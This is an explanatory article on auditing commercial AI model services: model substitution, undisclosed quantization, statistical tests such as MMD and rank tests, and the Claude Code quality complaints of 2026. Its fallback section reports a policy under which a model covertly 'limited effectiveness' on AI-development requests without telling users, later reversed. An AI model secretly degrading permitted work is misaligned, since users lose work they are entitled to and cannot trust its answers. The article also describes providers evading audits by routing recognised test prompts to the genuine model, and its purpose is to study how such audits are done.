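# Auditing commercial AI services against their advertised specifications

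## What AI services promise and who can check it

Many companies that build on large language models rent them. A language model is a program that continues text using billions of learned numbers called weights. The buyer's software sends the model a prompt over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the buyer pays by the amount of text that goes in and out. Sellers state in advance which model answers, how much text it can take, how fast it runs, what it costs and what happens to the customer's data. Any such statement that somebody could check is an advertised specification. Auditing an AI service means checking whether it meets its specifications, usually from outside the company that runs it. Most of the methods computer scientists have published for this date from 2024 or later. Accountants, food inspectors and pollution regulators have worked for much longer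 on the underlying problem that the seller knows more than the buyer.

### One purchase, traced

Suppose a developer wants to use gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI made and released with open weights, which means anyone may download it, run it and sell access to it. Companies that run the model and sell access to it are called hosts. To avoid opening an account with every host, the developer buys through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models through a single account. The developer's program sends a prompt, the model's name and a few settings, and receives text seconds later.

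The gateway decides which host receives each request. By default, OpenRouter passes over hosts that had significant outages in the last 30 seconds, then picks at random among the cheapest of the rest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. With three stable hosts at $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so the cheapest host is tried first for about 73 percent of requests and the most expensive for about 8 percent. A developer can name the hosts, forbid fallbacks to others, or exclude hosts that do not support every setting in the request. Without that last restriction, a host that does not recognise a setting may still receive the request and ignore the setting.

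Once OpenAI has made a model's weights public, it has no control over how a host runs the model. The host chooses the hardware, the software and the precision at which to store the weights. Storing them at lower precision, called quantization, makes the model cheaper to run because it takes up less space, but it also changes the answers slightly. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. OpenRouter lets buyers filter hosts by precision, and one of the options is "unknown".

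Models with closed weights usually pass through fewer companies before reaching the buyer. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access directly or through a few large cloud companies. Even then, a model's specification can depend on where the customer buys access. A footnote in a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Models overview* gave one Opus model a 200,000-token limit on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Other resellers, known as shadow APIs, claim to serve official models but don't document where their answers come from. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a test for such resellers, explains that the reseller controls which endpoint (one address at which one provider serves one named model) handles each request, and that the user cannot directly verify which model that is.

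In a client library for the gateway, listed on pkg.go.dev, each reply the developer receives has one field naming the model and another naming the host that served it. Both fields are plain text, so whoever sends the reply can write anything in them. Asking the model what it is hardly helps. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models, when asked, gave a family name and a maker at best, and that direct questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

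The text of a response doesn't settle the matter either, because models answer partly at random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1 become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5, and 47, 33 and 19 percent at temperature 2. An honest service can therefore give two different answers to the same question, and a cheaper model can happen to give the expected one. A provider may also swap models on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response can reveal this partial model substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) adds that it can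 result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as misrepresentation. Detecting it requires a pattern across many answers, which most tests compare with a reference, meaning a trusted source of the advertised model's answers. An auditor can run gpt-oss-120b on their own hardware to get reference answers, but has to buy a closed model's answers from the developer or an authorised seller.

### What sellers specify

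An auditor can find evidence about some specifications, mainly the model's identity, in the service's answers. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one fixed version whose weights and configuration it does not update. It also warns that the systems around the model, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and cause minor differences in behaviour. A change in the answers therefore does not by itself show that the weights have changed.

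An auditor can also measure accuracy from the answers, by asking questions with known solutions and counting the correct responses. Sellers promise very little about accuracy, however. Anthropic's *Models overview* advertises "top-tier results" in reasoning and coding without giving a figure to test, and Anthropic tells customers in its commercial terms not to rely on factual assertions without checking them independently. An auditor can check an accuracy claim once the seller names the questions, the settings and the score.

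Buyers can measure speed, context length and price while barely considering the content of the answers. Groq, a host, lists gpt-oss-120b at 500 tokens per second, which anyone can time. Anthropic lists a context length (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and a buyer can test this by sending a very long document and asking about its first page. The same model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a request with a 3,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer should cost 3.2 cents.

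Bills are harder to check than that sum suggests. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* priced input to the company's top model at $8 per million tokens, or $0.40 if the input was already cached from an earlier request. The buyer can count the tokens sent but cannot directly observe how many came from the cache and should therefore be billed at one-twentieth of the full price.

Customers cannot verify promises about data by querying the service. OpenAI has said since March 2023 that it does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. It also promises eligible customers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that it will keep neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. A server that secretly kept a copy would return the same words at the same speed. Someone has to inspect the seller's systems, or the seller has to supply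 evidence.

Customers who use a gateway are one step further removed from the model provider. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to endpoints with a zero-retention policy, but the filter relies on OpenRouter's own data-policy tags, which it describes as its "best knowledge" and not a definitive source. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* disclaim any warranty about how model providers handle, retain or train on data, and refer customers to each provider's own terms for uptime and performance. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* gives business customers a warranty, but it covers only whether the gateway's own service works as documented.

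### The parts of an audit

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets a set of criteria. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists much the same elements for any assurance engagement, along with a written report and a relationship among three parties. An audit of an AI service therefore needs a claim, a criterion, evidence, an auditor and a report.

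People often skip the criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether a service meets its claim. To test Groq's claim of 500 tokens per second, an auditor has to decide whether the figure is an average or a worst case, whether timing starts when the request is sent or when the first token arrives, and how long the prompt should be. The auditor might require a median of at least 500 tokens per second, counted from the first token, over 1,000 requests spread across a week. The timings are then the evidence, and readers of the report who disagree with the criterion can see what it was.

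With identity the difficulty is worse. Cai and colleagues write the criterion as an equation: the provider is honest if

$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$

for the prompts $x$ that the buyer sends, where $y$ is an answer, the left side is the probability that the service gives it and the right side is the probability that the advertised model would. The definition is clean and a little too strict. As *API-TAIL* objects, honest providers do not all serve a model in one canonical way. They differ in decoding settings and serving software, and few buyers would call those differences fraud. Its criterion is accordingly a range of legitimate configurations, and a service fails only if its answers fall outside the range. Somebody still has to decide what belongs in the range, and a seller's wording seldom helps. If the listing gives the model's name and is silent on precision, is a 4-bit version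 a departure?

Not everyone would call a test run from outside an "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep access to non-public information. It covers the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable models and excludes companies that only deploy other people's models, as most hosts and gateways do. The paper also distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures a system's properties. Checking an advertised specification is verification in this sense, though the claims are more modest and the checker often has much less access.

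### Who checks, and how much they can see

ISO classifies audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party checks it, and in a third-party audit, an independent body such as a certifier or regulator does. A gateway can fit more than one category. OpenRouter acts as a customer checking its suppliers when it tracks the speed of every host over a rolling five-minute window, but it also acts as a seller vouching for its own service when it shows the results to its buyers.

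"Third party" also has a second meaning in writing on AI. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, use it for researchers who test a company without its knowledge or approval, and call the auditors a company hires "external". Under ISO's wording, both could count as third parties if they are independent. Uninvited researchers have no obligation to the company, but they have only a customer's access, which the company can revoke. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. Hired auditors get more access but have a reason to want to be hired again. The company's own staff have the most access, but the company decides whether to disclose their findings.

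At a minimum, an auditor has the same access as any paying customer, who can send prompts and read the text that comes back. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong, because a provider that recognises test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Cai and colleagues call this tactic benchmark evasion.

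Small changes to a model are also hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of original models from that of quantized copies, and their accuracy was around 50 percent, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98 percent of the time. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token and allow a finer comparison. In March 2025, seven of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed offered these in some form, with OpenAI and DeepSeek returning them for the top 20 candidates at each step. Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon's Bedrock and Nebius offered none. Providers decide how much of this data to return and can stop returning it.

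Beyond that, the auditor needs the provider's cooperation. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish white-box access to the weights and internal workings from outside-the-box access to documentation, code and deployment details. Evidence on data retention would have to come from outside-the-box access. A provider can also offer attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software and model it is running. Even with generous access, a determined provider could still deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. The auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level.

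### Two ways to be wrong

Any test that relies on samples can accuse an honest seller or miss a dishonest one. Consider a baker who advertises 500-gram loaves, where honest loaves typically vary by 20 grars either way. A shopper buys ten and complains if they average under 490 grams. An honest baker will draw a complaint about 6 percent of the time, which is the test's false positive rate. If the baker makes every loaf 20 grams light, the shopper will complain about 94 percent of the time, which is the test's power. If only one loaf in ten is light by that amount, power drops to about 11 percent. To detect this more often, the shopper can buy more loaves or raise the threshold, though a higher threshold also means more complaints against honest bakers.

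A provider may substitute a cheaper model for the advertised one on a tenth of its requests. *API-TAIL* reports results for a test built to detect this with 200 requests and under 16 cents in charges. The test's false positive rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 endpoints that made no substitutions, and it detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tried.

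Those figures are good for one audit but more worrying when the test is applied across a market. Suppose ten of 100 endpoints cheat in this way. At 69 percent power, the test catches about seven of them. At a false positive rate of 6.9 percent, it also flags about six of the 90 honest endpoints, so nearly half of those flagged are honest. Running the test again would clear most of the honest ones if they were flagged by chance. But *AgentProv* (2026) found that tests on text can also wrongly flag honest providers because of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a provider adds before the customer's own words. An endpoint flagged for that reason will probably fail the second test as well.

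## How the delivered service comes to differ from the advertised one

A failed test shows that a service's answers differ from those the auditor expected, but not why. The provider may be cheating, may have made a mistake it hasn't noticed, or may have announced the change in a notice the auditor never read. Fines and lost customers can deter cheating, but they do nothing about a fault nobody knows of. When a change is announced, customers mostly need time to test the new service and the option of staying on the old one.

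### Cheaper models and lower precision

In model substitution, the plainest form of cheating, the seller takes an order for an expensive model, answers with a cheaper one and keeps the difference. Prices from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and also sells access to them, give an idea of the sums. In early September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed off-peak prices of $0.66 per million input tokens and $1.98 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and $0.22 and $0.66 for the smaller V4 Flash. On traffic with three input tokens for every output token, a reseller that bought Flash and sold it as Pro at these prices would gain $0.66 per million tokens, and twice that at peak hours, when both models' prices double.

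Undisclosed quantization lets a host use less hardware. The weights of V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released later that month, take up about 510 gigabytes at the official release's 8-bit precision. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), from the chip-rental company Yotta Labs, estimates that the model needs a server with eight AI chips, because four of Nvidia's H200s would barely hold the weights. At 4 bits, the weights would take up about 255 gigabytes, and four chips would be enough. A host that quantizes a model without disclosing it has a better excuse than one that substitutes a different model, since the weights still derive from the advertised one. The listing is false if it states a higher precision than the host uses, but if it doesn't mention precision, the customer has a grievance even though the listing contains no false statement. Poor answers are weak evidence that a host was trying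 to save hardware, because configuring an open model wrongly can do as much damage without saving any.

It is sometimes hard to say whether a practice departs from the advertised service. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, delegates parts of a job to subagents, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays complaints from Reddit users that these often run on Haiku, a cheaper model than the one the user selected. This is visible in the detailed logs but not in the normal display. The users objected that nobody is watching during automated work, so a weak answer may be noticed only several steps later.

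### When cheating pays

Let $S$ be what a provider saves each month by cheating, $p$ the chance that somebody catches it in that month, and $L$ what it loses if caught, in refunds, departing customers and any legal penalty. Cheating pays when

$S > pL$.

A provider that cheats to save $1 per million tokens saves $10,000 a month if it serves 10 billion tokens a month. If it has a 10 percent chance of being caught each month, the loss from being caught has to exceed $100,000 to deter it. The cheating would last ten months on average, saving the same $100,000, and would have about a 28 percent chance of going undetected for a year.

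A provider can profit more by cheating on fewer requests. Suppose it swaps models on only a tenth of requests and saves $1,000 a month. If the chance of detection also drops to a tenth, to 1 percent, the loss needed to deter it stays at $100,000. If the chance drops to half a percent, the loss has to be $200,000. Partial substitution is therefore attractive whenever it lowers the risk proportionally more than the saving. A cheap test for it, such as *API-TAIL*'s, could matter, but only if somebody runs it regularly and customers act on the result.

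False accusations weaken the deterrent too. If an honest provider has a chance $f$ of being wrongly caught each month and suffers the same loss $L$, it expects to lose $fL$ a month, so cheating pays when $S > (p - f)L$. With $p$ at 10 percent and $f$ at 5 percent, the loss needed to deter cheating worth $10,000 a month doubles to $200,000. Raising the penalty also raises the expected loss for honest providers, because they pay it when wrongly caught.

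This assumes that the provider weighs the risks and cares about future sales. A small reseller that can close and reopen under another name may lose almost nothing from a scandal, while a large company with a reputation to protect may lose far more than $100,000.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In Claude Code, a Claude model reads, edits and runs a developer's code with little supervision. In the first half of April 2026, a user complained on GitHub that the tool had become useless for difficult work. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that post. The complaint included an analysis of 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening or changing a file. benvanik (2026) posted a version with the same counts, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering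 Workflows*. It includes a note that Claude produced it from "my extensive data", so it is unclear whose sessions were analysed.

The counts showed a large change in Claude's behaviour. It read 6.6 files for each edit it made from January 30 to February 12, and 2.0 from March 8 to 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6 percent to 34 percent, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call.

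Laurenzo's explanation was that Anthropic was cutting Claude's "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and that hiding this text had kept customers from noticing. Between March 5 and March 12, Claude Code went from showing nearly all of the text to showing none of it. To estimate how much Claude was still thinking, the analysis used the length of a coded signature attached to each passage, which had closely tracked the length of the visible text (a correlation of 0.97 across 7,146 passages). By that estimate, the typical passage had already shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month.

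Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the thinking affected only the display, but named two other changes that could have shortened the thinking itself. On February 9 the new model, Opus 4.6, had begun setting the length of its own thinking, and on March 3 Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting to medium, which he called the best compromise between quality and speed for most users. Claude Code had announced the lower default in a dialog box, and anyone could change it back. One user replied that he had learned of the change only when the quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work as a result. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power, and a spokesperson's denial that it degrades its models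 to cope with demand.

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave a fuller explanation, tracing the complaints to three changes. The first was the lower effort setting, which Anthropic said it introduced on March 4 and reversed on April 7. It had lowered the setting because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen.

The second, on March 26, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's pause. Claude Code was supposed to delete old thinking once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing its stored copy of the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances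 unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change came on April 16 and lasted four days. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in performance on one evaluation.

So customers had noticed a real decline. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies. But Laurenzo's analysis had not established the cause, and part of the decline it recorded still has no agreed explanation. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The timing fits the switch Cherny had mentioned to letting the model choose how long to think, but the April 23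 account omits it.

The user's work had also changed. The user ran at most three sessions at a time in February, but between five and ten or more in March, across ten projects. The published percentages imply roughly 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one, so the two samples may have involved different tasks. A script stopped Claude from quitting early 173 times in 17 days, compared with zero times before March 8. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the user wrote the script in response to the bad behaviour, and it may not have existed earlier to record anything. A better test would have run the same tasks twice, with one setting changed. Claude Code had a switch for the effort level and another for the self-chosen thinking time, so a customer could have tested both.

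Anthropic's own tests did not do much better. Before lowering the effort setting, the company had measured a slight loss of quality and accepted it. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated internal experiments also helped hide it, so finding the cause took more than a week. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality from the system prompt change. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the same version as customers and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

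An auditor checking Anthropic's API during those weeks would probably have found nothing wrong. Anthropic says the API was unaffected, and Claude Code users were still getting the model they had selected, but the software around it was faulty. A heavier penalty would not have exposed the bug any sooner, though it might have given Anthropic a reason to search harder. According to Anthropic, users helped by sending in specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

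### Fallback to another model

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and warned that another model would sometimes answer in its place. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request, and if one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 responds. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that it would tell users each time.

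By the autumn the rules had become more detailed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the user sees a notice, that a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, and that the answer is charged at that model's usual rate. Biology requests now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Users can turn switching off, and the conversation then pauses instead. On the API, switching is off unless the customer sets it up, and a blocked request returns a reason for stopping. Anthropic charges for refusals in biology and certain other categories even if Fable has written nothing.

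An auditor who asked Fable 5 virology questions through one of Anthropic's apps could find Opus's fingerprint in the answers and, without reading the labels, report a substitution. The practice isn't cheating, because the labels show each customer which model wrote each answer.

Anthropic at first left the labels out for one category of request. Its system card, the technical document published with the model, disclosed that Fable would detect requests aimed at developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. The launch notice did not include this topic in its list of screened topics. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) records that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made these cases visible too. Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard was that users can probe a visible one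 for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. That is a serious argument about misuse. But the system card could not show which answers were affected, so a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had limited it or Fable had simply failed, and anyone measuring Fable's accuracy on such questions would have had the same problem.

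### Old names and new models

When a provider retires a model, requests that still use its name can either fail or go to a different model. On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash and temporarily directed requests for the old name to the new model. It also announced that from September 14 all requests for V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price, until V4.1 Pro was ready. In an email to its API customers, DeepSeek said V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics" (lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*).

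The second redirection never happened. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026, in Chinese) reported that DeepSeek said on September 11 it would keep V4 Pro available after the deadline in response to user demand, with billing unchanged.

DeepSeek gave customers four days' public notice of its plan to retire V4 Pro and route them to Flash. The change would have cut their bills, with a million output tokens at peak hours costing $1.20 instead of $3.96. The objections collected in The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) were about control. One developer had validated a workflow on the old model and did not want to start testing a new one on live customers. Another, who made educational software, said that every change of model forced a new review of content safety.

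They also had reason to doubt that the new model was better at everything. In DeepSeek's own results, compiled by Yotta Labs, V4.1 Flash solved 74.2 percent of the tasks in one programming benchmark, compared with 62.7 percent for V4 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 percent without tools, compared with 42.7 percent for V4 Pro. The switch would probably have helped a customer running a coding assistant, but a customer whose service answered specialist questions might have received worse answers, though at a lower price.

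A provider can also change a model without changing its name. On October 17, DeepSeek began serving an updated V4.1 Flash under the same name and at the same price, and published the new weights. The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 42.6 percent. An auditor who compared reference answers collected in September with the service's answers in November would have been comparing two different models, and could have flagged DeepSeek for an improvement it had made public.

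## Testing a service against a trusted copy of the model

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can generate fresh reference answers at a known precision instead of using ones collected months ago. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for resellers that takes its reference answers from other endpoints when the model is closed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the approach that most later work builds on or competes with. But running a trusted copy of a model may be impractical even when its weights are open. Gao, Liang and Guestrin could not run the largest Llama model they studied, which has 405 billion weights, so they could only compare the services hosting it with one another.

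An auditor can also set up the reference wrongly. Before a chat model receives a prompt, software wraps the prompt in a template of standard text, and the default template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that the token counts reported by the hosts did not fit this template but matched the older one for Llama 3, so they used the older one. With the default template, they might have flagged honest hosts.

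### Comparing two sets of answers

Let $P$ be the distribution of the reference's answers to a prompt and $Q$ the distribution of the service's. The null hypothesis is that the service is honest, so $P = Q$ for every prompt in the test. The auditor sees only samples from these distributions, so the test calculates a p-value, the probability that an honest service would produce samples at least as different from the reference's as the ones observed. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 5 percent, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and flags the service. The threshold is also the false positive rate the auditor is willing to accept.

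The auditor next needs a measure of how different two sets of answers are. Counting exact matches works for one-word answers but not for long ones. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two 50-token answers to the same open-ended prompt will rarely be identical, even if the same model wrote both. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which gives credit for partial matches:

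$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$

Here $k$ is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The first term is the average similarity between two reference answers, the second is the average between two service answers, and the third is twice the average between a reference answer and a service answer. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages are the same and the MMD is zero. If the service's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the reference answers, the MMD is positive.

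The best kernel they tried was also one of the simplest. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$

where $L$ is the maximum length and the bracketed condition counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false.

Suppose the auditor sends the same prompt twice to the reference model and twice to the service, and each answer is three tokens long, written here as three letters. The reference gives ABC and ABD, and the service gives AEC and FEC. The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. Between the reference and the service, ABC matches AEC in two positions and FEC in one, while ABD matches AEC in one and FEC in none, so the average over the four pairs is 1. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2(1) = 2.

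A permutation test shows whether 2 is large. If the service runs the same model as the reference, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, and each of the three ways to divide the four answers into two pairs was equally likely.

| First pair | Second pair | Matches within first | Matches within second | Average across pairs | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABD | AEC, FEC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
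| ABC, AEC | ABD, FEC | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |
| ABC, FEC | ABD, AEC | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |

The true division gives the largest value possible, but an honest service would produce that result one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3. No set of four answers could give a lower p-value, so the auditor can't use so few to show that a service is dishonest. With four answers from each side, there are 35 possible divisions, and the p-value can fall just below 3 percent. Real audits have far too many divisions to list, so the software tries perhaps a thousand at random. An auditor with plenty of reference answers can also compare the reference with itself many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance, as Gao and colleagues did for their main results.

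The MMD with a Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If the reference answers AB and CD equally often, while the service answers AD and CB equally often, the MMD is exactly zero even though the two never give the same answer. Real changes to a model rarely leave all these frequencies unchanged. A more practical weakness is that one missing character at the start of an answer shifts everything after it out of position.

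### An audit of 31 Llama endpoints

Before testing any companies, Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on models they had altered themselves. The alterations included quantization and a watermark, which biases the choice of words so that the text can be identified. They asked each model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and collected about ten answers to each prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5 percent threshold, the median power was 77.4 percent.

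Power varied widely around that median, as some of their results for quantized models show:

| Model | Power against 4-bit copy | Power against 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test flagged the unaltered models 4 to 7 percent of the time, so a detection rate of 6 or 8 percent is barely distinguishable from false alarms. The test detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B fairly easily but could barely detect the 8-bit copy of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor could not have predicted this difference from the models' names or sizes.

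The test also loses power when a host returns text without showing how it divides into tokens, because the auditor then has to compare character by character. For the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, power fell from 93 to 38 percent. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised it to about 100 percent. The test caught all swaps between different model families, even when comparing characters.

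In the summer of 2024, the team audited 31 endpoints at nine companies, covering four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit precision as legitimate and counted a service as different only if it differed from both at a 1 percent threshold. They ran each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the runs rejected it. The most expensive of the three prompt sets cost 93 cents on the most expensive endpoint.

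Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. These failures do not show that anyone swapped models. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, but its answers looked more like Llama's with less randomness. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it gave "St. Martin's Press, 1988" as the publisher and year in all three published samples, while the reference's samples varied. The auditors had requested a temperature of 1, and the host could have produced this pattern by ignoring that setting.

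Buyers also can't tell from a failed audit whether the service is worse than the reference. On a set of programming problems, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B solved 6 percent, compared with 67 percent for the 32-bit reference and 39 percent for the 16-bit one. But Amazon's Llama 3 8B, which also failed the audit, solved 19 percent, compared with 17 percent for its reference.

The 20 passes do not rule out 8-bit quantization of the smaller models. Under the audit's stricter rules, the test still detected every 4-bit copy, but it never detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B and detected 8-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B only 12 percent of the time. The host Together, which had disclosed that it used quantization, passed on all four models. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together, and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The team also released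 its code and about a million answers, so anyone who suspects favouritism can repeat the analysis.

### Ranking one answer per prompt

Asking the same question ten times is unusual behaviour for a customer, and a provider that notices it can send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that asks each question only once. The questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary traffic. The work moves to the auditor's own computer:

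1. The auditor sends 100 different prompts to the service and gets one answer to each. The reference model answers each prompt 100 times.
2. The auditor uses the reference model to score every answer, from both sides. At each position in an answer, the reference ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer made up entirely of the reference's first choices scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and less expected words raise the score.
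3. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If 70 of them have lower scores, its position is 0.70. A random number settles ties.
4. The auditor checks whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. A quantized model tends to choose slightly less expected tokens, which would push its answers towards one end. To measure unevenness, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the $n$ positions sorted from lowest to highest as $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, it is

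$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$

where $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$ is where the $i$-th position would be if they were perfectly spaced. With four prompts, those places are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 are close to them and give a statistic of about 0.02. Positions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78, which an honest service would reach less than one time in a hundred.

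To test the method on mixed traffic, Zhu and colleagues sent a share of the requests to a quantized copy and the rest to the original. They varied the share from zero to 100 percent and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a useless one would score 0.05, the false positive rate. Against 4-bit copies, the rank test scored 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.59 for Mistral 7B and 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B. The MMD test scored 0.63, 0.50 and 0.21 with the same number of requests to the service. On programming prompts, however, the MMD test did slightly better than the rank test for Gemma. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies.

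The comparison is fair in what an auditor pays the service, but the rank test used 10,000 reference answers. The MMD test also had only 100 answers from the service, fewer than half as many as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

A trial on commercial services showed that the MMD test is sensitive to small shifts in text. It flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank test flagged it 19 percent of the time. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one place. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged Mistral 7B only 21 percent of the time. Both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita more than 90 percent of the time, so that result does not depend on either test alone.

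Zhu and colleagues have not tried the rank test against a provider that knows how the test works. Such a provider could guess which prompts would give its substitute model an unusual rank and send only those to the original model.

### How far text can take an auditor

Cai and colleagues are more pessimistic about tests on text. Their classifiers were right about half the time at distinguishing original models from quantized ones. That result doesn't rule out the tests above, because a classifier labels each answer separately, while a two-sample test pools hundreds. A classifier that was right 52 percent of the time would be useless on a single answer, but its small advantage would become obvious over several thousand. The high power of the MMD test against most 4-bit copies shows that their text contains a signal.

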